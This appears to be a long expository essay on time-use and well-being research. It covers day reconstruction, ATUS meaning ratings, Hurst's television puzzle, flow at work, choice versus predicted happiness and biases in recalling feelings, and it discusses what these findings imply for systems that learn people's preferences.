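In *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities* (2009), White and Dolan adapted the day reconstruction method to cover thoughts as well as feelings. They report that people get relatively little pleasure from work or from time with children but consider both rewarding. According to a British Psychological Society summary, work scored highest of all activities on reward, time with children scored nearly as high, and commuting scored low on both pleasure and reward.

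This may help to explain why childcare came second when Krueger and colleagues asked 252 women in Texas how much they liked thirteen activities in general, but ninth in ratings of actual episodes. Krueger and colleagues distrust such general answers, as explained earlier, but White and Dolan suggest that "I enjoy my kids" may be true if enjoyment includes reward as well as pleasure. Both could be right, since a general question lets people decide what they are rating.

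The Bureau of Labor Statistics releases the 2021 answers to the ATUS question about meaning only as raw data, so rankings come from outside analysts. FlowingData's *Where We Find Meaning in the Everyday* ranks 33 kinds of activity by how meaningful people found them. Looking after children from other households came first, religious practice second and looking after children at home third. Work came 20th, and relaxing and leisure, which includes television, came 32nd. Medical care came eighth, although it was among the most unpleasant activities in the Princeton survey.

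*COVID-19 and Subjective Well-Being in the United States* (Song, 2025) makes it possible to compare happiness and meaning ratings for the same episodes. Song combined the 2013 and 2021 modules, with 15,466 respondents and 45,409 rated episodes, and estimated how much each feature of a person or an episode adds to a rating when the other features are held constant. The table gives the differences between Song's estimates for two major ATUS categories and the estimate for leisure, in points on the 0-to-6 scale.

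| Compared with socialising, relaxing and leisure | Happiness, ages 15–44 | Meaning, ages 15–44 | Happiness, ages 45–85 | Meaning, ages 45–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | −0.68 | +0.30 | −0.26 | +0.42 |
| Caring for household members | +0.22 | +0.97 | −0.01 | +0.82 |

In both age groups, people were less happy at work than in leisure but found work more meaningful. A system designed to maximise happiness would therefore learn from these figures to shift time from work to leisure, while one designed to maximise meaning would learn to do the opposite. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, and the leisure category combines television with seeing friends. For caring, the figures probably understate the gap in meaning, because Song's estimates count the presence of children separately, which adds another 0.4 to 0.5 points.

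Meaning is also an imperfect measure of endorsement, because a respondent may find a hospital visit highly meaningful and still wish it had been unnecessary.

### What changed between 2013 and 2021

Song mainly aimed to compare the two years. Song used only March to December of 2013 to match the ten months of the 2021 module, which fell during the pandemic.

Among people aged 15 to 44, average happiness fell from 4.35 to 4.18, stress rose from 1.45 to 1.70, and tiredness fell slightly. After Song adjusted for personal characteristics and health, the fall in happiness was 0.12 and the rise in stress was 0.16. When Song also adjusted for what people were doing, where, when, for how long and with whom, the differences shrank to 0.05 and 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the change therefore seems to come from younger people spending their days differently. The type of activity,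 when it started and who was present mattered most.

For people aged 45 to 85, the unadjusted averages changed little between 2013 and 2021. But after full adjustment for differences in income, education, health and other factors, the 2021 respondents reported more pain (by 0.11) and sadness (by 0.06) and found their activities less meaningful (by 0.12). Changes in how people spent their time did not explain these results. Song suggests this was because many had lost relatives or friends, but did not test that explanation directly.

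The same group's rating of their lives as a whole rose from 7.21 to 7.49 on a ladder from worst to best possible life, while the meaning they found in particular moments fell. A system trained on only one of these answers would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

The two surveys were eight years apart, so some of the changes may have happened before the pandemic. The results still matter for preference learning because they show that average ratings from one period can become outdated, in this case partly because the situations behind them changed.

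### The same activity in different situations

Who people are with makes a clear difference to how they feel. In the Princeton survey, men found 18 percent of their time alone unpleasant and women 22 percent, compared with 12 and 13 percent of their time with friends. With co-workers the figures were 26 and 28 percent, largely because people see co-workers at work. With a boss they rose to 47 and 31 percent, though that gap between men and women could easily be due to chance. In Texas, commuting with someone else raised net affect to the average for the whole day.

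How people feel in company also depends on their sex and age. Men found time with their parents unpleasant 7 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for women. For time with children, the figures were 10 percent for men and 18 percent for women. Men spent more of their time with children travelling or watching television, while women spent more of it on care and chores, but sizeable differences remained when Krueger and colleagues compared the same activities. Song found that the presence of friends added 0.43 points to the happiness of people over 45, with activity, place and time held constant. For younger people the estimate was 0.11 and could not be distinguished from zero.

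Evidence on place is more mixed. *Working from Home and Emotional Well-Being during Major Daily Activities* (Restrepo and Zeballos, 2023) used ATUS data to compare 563 people who worked from home on the diary day with 1,085 who worked elsewhere. On an index combining the ratings, people working at home scored 0.15 standard deviations higher during work, a barely statistically significant difference. They scored 0.63 standard deviations higher when eating out, and there was no clear difference when they relaxed, cooked or ate at home. A restaurant meal may be more of a treat after a day in the house than as a quick lunch near the office. But the two groups were very different, with 78 percent of the home workers holding a degree against 30 percent of the others, and adjusting for education, pay and occupation may not fully account for the differences between them.

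The largest study of momentary feelings and work uses data from Mappiness, a British smartphone app. The app prompts users at random times to rate how they feel on a sliding scale (University of Sussex, *Misery of work second only to illness*). *Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) analysed more than a million reports collected from tens of thousands of users since August 2010. Paid work ranked below all of the other 39 activities except being ill in bed, and people were 7 to 8 percent less happy when working than when not (The Conversation, *Happiness mapped*). The size of this drop varied significantly with where they worked, including whether they were at home. Work lowered happiness even when people combined it with something pleasant, although people are described as positive about work when they reflect on its value (LSE, *Are you happy while you work?*).

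Mappiness may overstate how low work ranks for happiness. In the Princeton survey, people were less happy during housework, education, medical care, household management and looking after adults than during work. The two studies used different countries, samples and questions, so the evidence that work ranks low is stronger than the evidence for its exact rank.

Time of day affects some feelings much more than others. In Song's younger group, people were about 1.6 points more tired during activities that began around 9 p.m. than during those that began around 11 a.m., with activity, place and company held constant. Happiness did not differ reliably by hour. The U-index in the Princeton survey was 21.7 percent on Mondays and 13.7 percent on Sundays. Almost half of the gap between weekdays and weekends comes from people doing different things. The rest remains when the mix of activities is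 the same, so an hour of cooking probably feels slightly different on a Sunday than on a Monday.

Choice may be part of the reason, but the evidence is indirect because the Princeton survey and the ATUS module do not ask people whether they chose an activity or had to do it. Krueger and colleagues found the lowest U-index during activities that are mostly voluntary, such as worship, exercise and socialising. Unemployed people were particularly sad while looking for work and watching television. An evening of television may feel different to someone who has looked forward to it all day than to someone who has had nothing else to do.

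Most of this evidence shows that a situation raises or lowers ratings, not that it reverses anyone's ranking of two activities. Song's model assumes that being with friends has the same effect on ratings whatever people are doing, so it could not show a reversal. The home-working comparison comes closer, since people working from home that day felt much better in restaurants than people who weren't, but no better on the sofa. To show a reversal, researchers would need to follow the same people on days when they work from home and days when they don't.

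### How much does an activity label reveal?

Average ratings can differ clearly between activities even though individual ratings vary much more. In the Princeton data, 18.6 percent of intervals across all activities were unpleasant. The variance of this yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), or about 0.15. The variance between the U-index values of the twenty main activities, weighted by number of episodes, is only about 0.004. The activity label therefore accounts for roughly 2 to 3 percent of the variation in whether an interval was unpleasant.

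Knowing the label of someone's current activity wouldn't help a system guess whether the activity was unpleasant. Even looking after an adult, which had the highest U-index, was unpleasant only 34 percent of the time, so the best guess would be "pleasant" for all twenty activities. That guess would be right about 81 percent of the time, with or without the labels. The labels would still improve the system's estimates of the probability that an activity is unpleasant, which can matter when it chooses between two options.

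Adding the rest of the situation helps explain how people feel, but only modestly. In Song's younger group, personal characteristics and health explained 10 percent of the variation in happiness. Adding activity, place, company, starting time and duration raised this to 21 percent. In the older group, the share rose from 12 to 16 percent. The full set of factors explained more of the variation in stress, with 27 percent in the younger group and 25 percent in the older one.

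Song's model left about four-fifths of the variation in happiness unexplained in both groups. The unexplained part includes lasting differences in temperament, details that no code captures (such as an argument during dinner), combinations of activity and context that the model leaves out, and inconsistency in how people rate their happiness. More data could help with the first three. These figures don't show how large each part is.

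People differ a great deal in how much of their time is unpleasant. In Texas, women in the top third on a short depression measure spent 31 percent of their time in an unpleasant state, compared with 13 percent in the bottom third. The worst-off tenth accounted for 38 percent of all unpleasant time, so unpleasant feelings dominated about two-thirds of their day on average. But the study covered only one day per person, so it cannot distinguish women who are usually unhappy from those who were having a bad day.

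Groups can also differ because they spend their time differently or because they feel differently during the same activities. Krueger and colleagues calculated what each group's U-index would be if everyone felt the same during a given activity and only their use of time differed. On weekdays, people aged 25 to 64 had a U-index 4.3 points higher than people over 65, and differences in activities accounted for 2.5 of those points, mostly because the younger group worked more. People with low family incomes had a U-index 4.2 points higher than people with high family incomes, but activities explained none of that gap. The poorer group spent slightly more time on activities that people generally rate as less unpleasant, but felt worse while doing them. Activity labels would therefore help a system account for the difference between workers and pensioners, but would mislead it about the difference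 between rich and poor households.

Some feelings depend on the situation more than others do. For each feeling in the Texas study, Kahneman and Krueger compared how much it varied within a woman's day with how much its daily average varied between women. Worry, depression and feeling criticized varied relatively more between women, while frustration and impatience for an episode to end varied relatively more within a day. A system trying to learn when someone wants something different might therefore learn more by asking whether she is impatient for an activity to end than by asking whether she is worried.

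## Do feelings during an activity show what people prefer?

Between 2003 and 2005, working-age Americans watched 16.4 hours of television a week and listened to 0.2 hours of music. Yet in the Princeton survey, people found television unpleasant 18.1 percent of the time and music none of the time. In *Thoughts on "National Time Accounting"*, the economist Erik Hurst (2009) asked why people who feel this way don't switch off the television and turn on the radio. He argued that listening is as passive as watching, and that a good music system costs no more than a good television. He suggested that either people are persistently irrational or the U-index (the share of time in which the strongest feeling is negative) doesn't measure what its designers intended.

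The answer affects estimates of how well-being has changed over time. Krueger and colleagues combined their ratings with older diaries to estimate how the unpleasant share of Americans' days changed between 1965 and 2003. It fell by 6.2 percent for men and 1.0 percent for women. When Krueger, at Hurst's request, gave television the same score as music, the declines grew to 11.7 percent for men and 6.2 percent for women.

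The comparison with music is less reliable than it looks. Krueger and colleagues had ratings for only 22 intervals of listening to music, compared with 1,946 of television. None of the 22 was unpleasant, but the true rate could still be as high as about 13 percent. The ATUS also records only main activities, so the 0.2 hours excludes music people listened to while doing something else. Hurst concedes in a footnote that music may be the activity with the wrong score. But the puzzle remains without music, because exercise had a U-index of 7.4 and took up only 2.2 hours a week, and religious activities had a U-index of 6.4 and took up only 2.0.

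### Sought-out sadness and the published reply

Hurst's explanation is that people sometimes want to feel bad. He went to see *Million Dollar Baby* expecting to be very sad, and was. He watches thrillers for the stress, and he watched the Miami Dolphins every week of a season in which they won one game and lost fifteen. If a film makes someone feel more sad than happy, the U-index counts it as unpleasant, even though she may have paid to see it because she wanted to feel sad.

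He is right that a negative feeling can be part of what someone wants. But the Princeton averages suggest that such feelings explain little of television's poor score. Stress during television averaged 1.17, well below the 1.53 for all activities. Sadness was slightly above average, at 0.82 against 0.66, but most of that difference disappears once each respondent's own average is subtracted. These averages could still conceal a few harrowing films among many hours of mildly dull programmes.

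Krueger (2009), who edited the volume in which the critique appeared, called Hurst's objection "a valid point" in *Introduction and Overview*. He added that exercise can hurt while raising happiness even more, and that positive and negative feelings tend to move in opposite directions over the whole day. In *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) answer several other critics by name but not Hurst, and describe television only as "affectively average". They defend the U-index more generally as a measure of one aspect of well-being. They would not expect governments to minimise it, but hope it will point to situations worth investigating.

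That is a reasonable defence of an official statistic, but it helps much less if the ratings are used as a reward model, because a system trained on them would be optimised to push the score as far as possible.

To infer from such ratings that Maria, the nurse in the earlier example, would prefer music to television, one has to assume that:

- she would feel much as current listeners do
- another hour of music would feel as good as the average hour
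- nothing matters to her except how she feels during the activity.

Hurst's dilemma adds an assumption about behaviour, which is that people mostly do what they want to do. All four can fail.

### Other people's hours, and the next hour

Surveys collect ratings of an activity only from people who do it. Hurst uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. In the table below, higher scores mean the activity is more unpleasant. Person 1 cooks and watches television, person 2 walks and watches television, and person 3 only watches television.

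| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | True average | Average in a survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Walking | 18 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Television | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Television is the least unpleasant activity on average across these three people, but it ranks last in the survey. This is because only the people who like cooking or walking rate those activities, while everyone rates television. The same thing may well happen in real data on exercise and choir singing.

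Differences in temperament add to the problem. Hurst points out that removing each respondent's own average shrinks the gap between the U-indexes of television and exercise from 10.7 points to 3.8. But that adjustment can't account for person 1, who is cheerful enough but hates walking. To address this, Krueger suggests statistical methods for handling self-selection, or an experiment that assigns activities at random. For example, researchers could ask a random half of the volunteers to replace an hour of television with a walk, then compare the two halves' ratings.

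Hurst also suspected that television gets lower ratings because people watch it late in the day, when they are tired. This probably matters less, because the Princeton U-index doesn't include tiredness and Song's later estimates for people under 45 show no reliable difference in happiness by hour.

Even one person's averages can mislead. Economists expect people to divide their time so that the next hour of each activity is worth about the same to them, but the averages can still differ widely. Suppose Maria has three free hours. Her first hour of music is worth 6 to her, the second 3 and the third 1, while every hour of television is worth 4. Her best evening is one hour of music and two of television, for a total of 14. Her records would show an average of 6 for music and 4 for television, and a system that therefore gave her three hours of music would reduce her total to 10.

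Falling enjoyment probably explains much of why people spend little time on exercise, since exercise tires them out. It explains less about music, which averaged only 0.2 hours a week, or under two minutes a day. Most people must have recorded no music at all on a typical day, so falling enjoyment during the activity can't explain why they didn't start. Testing this explanation would require ratings from early and late in the same episode, which these surveys don't collect.

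### The cost of starting

A rating of how someone feels during an activity also leaves out the effort of starting it. Watching television takes one press of a button, while choir practice means finding the music and driving across town. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, an experience-sampling study with 41,461 reports, gives an idea of how often people struggle to start things. Participants described a self-control conflict in 33.9 percent of their reports. Just over half of these conflicts were about starting something, and the rest were about keeping going or resisting a temptation. Studying was the most common thing people struggled to start, so many of the participants were presumably students, and the proportions may differ for other groups.

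Whether to count the effort of starting an activity as part of a preference depends on how the answer will be used. Someone predicting what Maria will do on Tuesday should include it, but someone trying to help her should consider it separately, because a lift might remove most of that effort without changing how much she wants to sing.

### Later benefits, duty and meaning

People do many things for what comes afterwards. Another of the volume's critics, the economist David Cutler, points out that people work partly for the pleasure of spending their wages later. Krueger replies that a representative sample of moments will include the spending as well as the work, so the national total isn't biased. But he accepts that the later pleasure is hard to trace back to the activity that paid for it, which a system would need to do to advise one person about one activity.

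Some activities seem to have a value that never arrives as pleasure at all. Loewenstein (2009), in *That Which Makes Life Worthwhile*, takes the example of education, which had one of the worst U-indexes in the Princeton survey. Younger students may expect higher pay. But Loewenstein's university also runs courses for senior citizens, who have little to gain in that way, and the waiting list is half as long as the list of participants. He thinks they want to understand more, whether or not it makes them happier. (They may also enjoy the classes more than a nineteen-year-old does, which the survey's average would not reveal.)

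Activities done out of duty are even harder to judge by how they feel. Caring for an adult had the highest U-index of any activity in the survey. Loewenstein describes a Thanksgiving holiday in Florida that he and his wife's family spent largely looking after her ailing father. The holiday would have scored very badly, but he believes the family was expressing its love for her father, and he doesn't think anyone would conclude that people should spend less time caring for their parents. Loewenstein's own father was so hungry in a prisoner-of-war camp that he dug up worms to eat, yet he once told his son that the camp had been the peak experience of his life.

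Loewenstein admits that a memory of that kind may leave out much of the misery. His medical example is stronger because it doesn't depend on memory. He and two colleagues followed 71 patients who had received a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into an external bag. Some of the colostomies were permanent and others were potentially reversible. Over six months, patients with permanent colostomies became happier, while those with reversible ones became less happy on one scale and stayed about the same on another. People seem to adapt better to a condition when they have stopped hoping for it to end. This difference in happiness is not a good reason for doctors to stop performing reversible operations.

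Loewenstein also suspects that people mix up how an activity feels with how much they value it. During a run with a friend he jogs with almost every day, he asked whether the friend was enjoying it. The friend said yes, but after they talked it over, he decided that he actually felt rather bad and had been reporting that the run was worthwhile. One conversation can't show how common this is, but if many people answer this way, ratings meant to measure feelings also reflect what people endorse, which makes them weaker evidence of feeling than their designers intended.

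### What people want while they are doing something else

Hurst uses the time people spend on an activity as a guide to what they want. In desire sampling, researchers ask people about their desires directly. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, prompted 205 adults several times a day for a week and asked whether they had just felt a desire. If they had, they were asked how strong it was, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. The participants reported 7,827 desires, most of them unproblematic. They acted on about 70 percent of the desires they didn't try to resist and about 17 percent of those they did try to resist.

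When someone gives in to a desire she was trying to resist, a time diary records the result as an ordinary activity. Anyone who uses time spent to measure preference will then count that time as evidence that she prefers the activity. If she resists, the diary doesn't record the desire at all.

Other researchers have reused these questions. In *Real-Life Self-Control is Predicted by Parietal Activity During Preference Decision Making*, participants received eight alarms a day for seven days, chose from 19 types of desire, and rated the strength of both the desire and any conflict from 1 to 6. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* used much the same form. *The Qwantify app dataset* is more useful here because it records what people desired along with their emotions and their social and physical situation, so researchers can compare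 what people wanted with how they felt at the same moment.

The study of self-control conflicts suggests that open struggles with self-control account for only a little of the time people spend watching television. Participants were resisting a temptation in 7.1 percent of all reports, and media made up 13.8 percent of those temptations, so about one report in a hundred involved resisting media. Americans in Hurst's sample spent roughly a seventh of their waking time watching television. However, someone who watches out of habit may not notice a conflict, and someone who fails to start studying may well end up in front of a screen. The low figure is therefore stronger evidence against constant temptation than against habit.

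### The paradox of work

Paid work presents the reverse of Hurst's puzzle, because by one measure people have their best experiences at work and still wish they were doing something else. In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) used experience sampling to follow 78 workers for a week. They assumed that people were in flow, a state of absorption in a demanding activity, whenever they rated both the challenge and their own skill above their personal average. Most flow occurred at work. Csikszentmihalyi's book *Flow* (1990) puts the share at 54 percent of reports while people were actually working and 18 percent during leisure. Yet Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre found that people were more motivated in leisure than at work, whatever the quality of the experience, and that at work they more often wished to be doing something else.

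Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre offered two explanations. Perhaps people follow the convention that work is something to escape, and overlook how they feel. Or perhaps they don't know how to organise free time and so waste it on passive entertainment.

Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, doubted that the paradox was real. They argued that high challenge and high skill might just be features of a job, and that people who wish they were doing "something else" may be comparing ordinary work with something especially pleasant, such as a date. They prompted 100 German employees seven times a day for a week and collected 4,504 complete reports, 92 percent of those possible. They measured flow directly with ten questions, along with happiness and tension, all on scales from 1 to 7.

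| | Flow | Happiness and satisfaction | Tension and worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Active leisure | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
| Passive leisure | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |
| Chores and other obligations | 4.71 | 4.97 | 2.91 |

Flow was highest at work, although active leisure came very close. But people were happier and less tense during both active and passive leisure, and passive leisure was mostly television, films and music. Playing music, painting, gardening and sport scored higher than work on both flow and happiness, so someone who thinks of these activities while working has a good reason to wish they were doing them instead.

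The paradox largely depends on whether a good experience means flow or happiness. People seem not to want what is good for them if it means flow, but their wishes and feelings mostly agree if it means happiness. Csikszentmihalyi's own *Finding Flow* also reports that adults are less happy than average at work. Engeser and Baumann didn't ask their participants whether they wanted to be doing something else, so their explanation is an inference from the averages. They also tested whether flow at work makes people happier in the leisure that follows, which would have given them a reason to value that flow, and found no sign of this.

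### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

The studies above compare feelings with behaviour or wishes. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones (2012) instead compared predicted happiness with choice. They gave about 2,700 people hypothetical dilemmas and asked which option would make them happier and which they would choose. One dilemma was between a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six.

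The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time, but the disagreements followed a pattern. In the job example, more people chose the higher salary than expected it to make them happier. Predicted happiness was the best single predictor of choice, but people also gave weight to their sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status.

If a reward model's errors mostly run in one direction, it will keep recommending sleep to people who want the money, even if it is right 83 percent of the time. The experiment also gives happiness a better chance of matching people's choices than a diary would, because it used people's predictions of how they would feel. Momentary reports record how they did feel, which may be different.

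Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so the same four researchers studied a real one in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts, which largely determine where they will work for the next few years. The students also said how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be in each post, and described features such as its prestige. Their choices implied substantially different trade-offs between those features than their expected well-being did. Expected life satisfaction came closer to the students' choices than expected happiness did, even when the researchers added up expected happiness over time, as Krueger and colleagues do for a day.

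Adding up feelings over time explained an important choice less well than one question about life as a whole. This is perhaps the most direct warning in the literature for a system that learns preferences. The same may not be true of choosing between television and a walk, where status and purpose matter less.

Benjamin and other colleagues have since proposed measuring well-being with surveys that use both kinds of question. People would rate many aspects of their lives, and their stated preferences between those aspects would determine how much each one counts. Researchers would first have to draw up a complete list of aspects and work out how to interpret the response scales, both of which are difficult.

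### Which should count when they disagree?

Kahneman's case for experienced utility rests on the mistakes people make when they choose. In a 1993 experiment, he and three colleagues had 32 people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. It involved more pain in total, but it ended less badly and people remembered it as better, so a system that treated this choice as a preference would give them more pain.

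People also mispredict how they would feel. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which people paralysed in accidents were in a fairly good mood more than half the time within a month. Healthy people who imagine being paralysed tend to overlook that their attention would move on to other things, and that someone who can no longer play football may take up chess. Reflective judgements can also depend on the order of the questions. Loewenstein describes a study in which the correlation between satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life was 0.32 when the question about life came first, and 0.67 when the question about marriage did. If people partly make up their judgements on the spot, it seems odd to use those judgements to overrule hours of misery that a person actually lived through.

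The case for reflective endorsement starts with people who value something other than happiness. Loewenstein asks who is entitled to say that happiness is the right measure of how their lives are going. Quadriplegics, for example, often report nearly normal levels of happiness but would still sacrifice a great deal to regain the use of their limbs. Many of them have lived both with and without paralysis, so it is hard to dismiss their wish as a failure of imagination.

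Loewenstein also objects to weighting every experience by its length. In one study by Krueger and colleagues, French women took 21 more days of holiday a year than American women. The researchers roughly calculated that including those days would lower the French U-index by only 0.58 points, which Loewenstein finds absurdly small. Rare, intense experiences matter to people out of proportion to the time they take. For example, someone may call a trip to the Grand Canyon wonderful even though they spent most of it in uncomfortable transport. Kahneman considered this disproportionate weighting a bias, but the people who do it generally think it natural.

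But endorsement can be distorted too. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Loewenstein quotes, warns that habit, fear and low expectations can shape even what people wish for. A woman who has never had the chance to get an education may sincerely say that she doesn't need one.

The strongest examples on each side differ in what people knew when they chose. If the people in the cold-water experiment learned that the longer trial only added pain, most would presumably change their minds. Loewenstein's wife already knew how the caring felt, and would do it again. A choice people would still make with accurate information about how it feels more plausibly counts as a preference than one they would change. On this view, a system should tell people about their feelings and then let them decide. This doesn't solve Nussbaum's case, because better information about feelings may not change low expectations.

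Kahneman moved some way in this direction in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he accepted that an account of well-being can't ignore what people want, but insisted that it can't ignore how they feel as they live either. The *Rejoinder* made a more practical proposal, to test whether accumulated feelings or life satisfaction better predicts health and mortality. The result would be worth knowing, but a measure that predicts how long people live can still fail to show what they want to do with their lives.

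### Questions to add

According to Stone and Krueger, many national statistical offices have adopted measures of subjective well-being since 2009. The main types cover life satisfaction, momentary feelings, and meaning or purpose. None of them measures whether respondents would rather have been doing something else. Krueger and colleagues suggested asking whether an activity was meaningful or a waste of time, which would help show whether people endorse the activity but not whether they want to do it.

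The table proposes a fuller set, with the answers Maria might give about her evening of television.

| Question | Maria's answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| What else could you realistically have done, and would you rather have done it? | Choir practice, yes, if I'd had a lift | A comparison with a real alternative, and the cost of starting |
| Did you choose this or have to do it, and what was it for? | I chose it, to rest | Duty and later benefits |
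| In the same situation, would you want more of it, less, or the same? | An hour less | The value of the next hour |
| Were you trying to resist it, or to stop? | The television no, the phone yes | Failures of self-control |
| Looking back, was it a good use of your time? | The first hour was | Endorsement |

The first question avoids the fault that Engeser and Baumann found in "something else", because the respondent has to name an option she actually had. The first four are best asked during the activity or soon after it, and the last one a day or more later, when she knows the evening's downsides. Five extra questions at every prompt would soon annoy people, but a phone could show one or two at random each time. It must also show the question about how she feels, because researchers need both answers about the same occasion to find out when people's feelings during an activity don't match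 what they want.

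## How well do people recall yesterday's activities and feelings?

Much of the evidence on how activities feel, including the Texas and Princeton surveys and the ATUS well-being module, comes from people describing the previous day. If Maria, the nurse in the earlier examples, reports on Wednesday that she was fairly happy while cooking on Tuesday, she may be remembering Tuesday or just reporting that she likes cooking. The average over thousands of people could be the same either way, but a system can learn from her reports how her feelings change with the situation only if she is remembering Tuesday.

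### Where the answer comes from

The psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore proposed in 2002 that how people answer questions about their feelings depends on when they are asked. As Neubauer, Scott and colleagues (2020) explain in *How was your day?*, a person can report a feeling by introspection while it lasts. Once it has passed, she can't retrieve the feeling itself, so she reconstructs it from episodic memory, her memory of particular events, such as burning the onions or her daughter telling a joke. If the question covers a long or vague period, such as how she usually feels when she cooks, she relies on general beliefs instead.

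In day reconstruction, respondents describe their episodes before rating them, which helps them retrieve details from episodic memory. But some episodes leave few details to retrieve. A respondent may remember nothing about forty minutes of folding laundry except that she did it, and she will then probably base her rating on what she thinks of laundry in general.

People also tend to give stronger ratings when they look back over longer periods, so their rating of a whole week is usually more intense than the average of their reports during it. Psychologists call this the memory-experience gap. *The “Memory-Experience Gap” for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias* suggests that the gap may come from how people summarise longer periods, rather than from a general tendency to remember feelings as stronger than they were. In that study, 399 people rated their feelings over several timeframes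 during one week, and later rated the same timeframes from memory. They rated the week as a whole higher than the average of its days, for both good and bad feelings. But when they rated the individual days from memory at the end of the week, they gave lower ratings than they had originally. Someone asked how angry she was this week, for example, may think of her angriest day because that seems to be what the question is about.

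When people recall a single day, their ratings differ from their momentary reports mostly for negative feelings. Neubauer and colleagues compared momentary reports with end-of-day ratings in two samples, one of 242 people aged 25 to 65 and one of 175 people aged 20 to 79. End-of-day ratings of negative feelings were higher than the average of the day's momentary ratings, but this gap was smaller among older people. For positive feelings, the gap was small and appeared only among people aged 66 to 79.

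### Peaks, endings and length

When people sum up an experience, they tend to rely on its most intense moment and its last one, a pattern called the peak-end rule. They also give little weight to how long it lasted, which is called duration neglect. These patterns help explain why most people in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the longer trial, since the worst moment was about equally bad in both trials.

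Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found much the same in a hospital. They asked 154 patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and afterwards to judge the total pain. These judgements correlated with the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad.

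Ordinary days have milder peaks, and earlier studies disagreed about whether the rule applies to them. In a much larger test, *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) collected 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in Germany and Poland, who were prompted four or five times a day for four weeks and then asked to look back. Such a test must account for the average of the momentary ratings, because people with high peaks usually have high averages too (the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.84 in two earlier studies). Peaks and endings still had a disproportionate influence on the later judgements. The size of that influence depended on the wording of the question, and people's best or worst week had more influence than their best or worst moment. Within a single day, Neubauer and colleagues found only small biases towards the peak and the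 most recent negative feelings.

Day reconstruction partly solves this problem, because researchers weight each rating by the episode's length. But Maria still gives only one rating for everything that happened within an episode. Suppose her happiness during homework was 3 for the first thirty minutes and 0 for the ten tearful minutes at the end. The true average is 2.25, but a rating based on the worst moment and the ending would be 0. Shorter episodes leave less room for this error, so people who divide their day into more episodes probably give more accurate ratings.

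Even a biased memory may predict someone's choices better than the feelings they reported at the time. Neubauer and colleagues cite a study of holidays in which people's overall memory of the trip predicted their desire to repeat it better than the ratings they gave while away. In another study, patients' remembered pain predicted whether they returned for a follow-up colonoscopy, but the pain they reported during the procedure did not. Someone forecasting whether Maria will return to choir practice should therefore ask how she remembers the last one, but helping her have a pleasant evening also requires knowing how she felt during practice.

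### Do the methods agree about activities?

As an early check, Kahneman and colleagues plotted the women's tiredness hour by hour in their 2004 *Science* paper and compared the curve with one from a separate experience-sampling study. In both, tiredness fell during the morning, reached its lowest point around midday and rose until bedtime. The match is reassuring, but it is a weak test of recall. Everyone knows that people are tired at night, so respondents who had forgotten the day entirely could have produced a similar curve by guessing.

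Averages for activities are also very repeatable. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, asked 229 employed women in Texas to reconstruct two Wednesdays two weeks apart. They calculated average net affect (positive feelings minus negative ones) for 22 activities on each day, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.96. Work went from 2.07 to 2.02 and commuting from 2.19 to 2.22. The largest change was for shopping and errands, which rose from 2.55 to 3.18. But these figures can't show whether people accurately remembered how they felt or relied on shared beliefs, such as that work is tedious, because either would produce equally repeatable averages.

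A better test collects both kinds of report about the same moments. Lucas and colleagues (2020) did this in two studies, reported in *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method*. The two kinds of report agreed closely on the total time people spent in each situation and on their average feelings in it. That supports using reconstructed days to rank activities for a population, as Krueger and colleagues did.

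Paid work may be an exception. The meta-analysis *Just how miserable is work?* compares feelings at work with feelings at other times across many studies. In day reconstruction studies, positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations lower at work. In real-time studies, they were 0.09 standard deviations higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People who reconstruct a working day may rely on the common belief that work is unpleasant. Lucas and colleagues found preliminary evidence that reconstructed ratings depend more than momentary ones on how pleasant people expect a situation to be.

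The evidence about work is weaker than it appears from those two figures. The difference between methods was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded an outlying study, and the two groups of studies covered different people in different jobs. Two real-time studies described earlier, Mappiness in Britain and Engeser and Baumann's in Germany, also found that people were less happy at work. Work's low rank is therefore probably not due to memory alone, though day reconstruction may exaggerate it.

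### Do they agree about people?

Researchers also want to know whether the two methods rank people similarly on happiness and stress. Dockray, Grant and colleagues (2010), in *A Comparison of Affect Ratings Obtained with Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied 94 working women on work and leisure days. The women rated their feelings in the moment six times over each 24 hours, then reconstructed the same hours at the end of the day. The correlations between the two methods ranged from 0.58 for stress on a working day to 0.90 for happiness on a leisure day.

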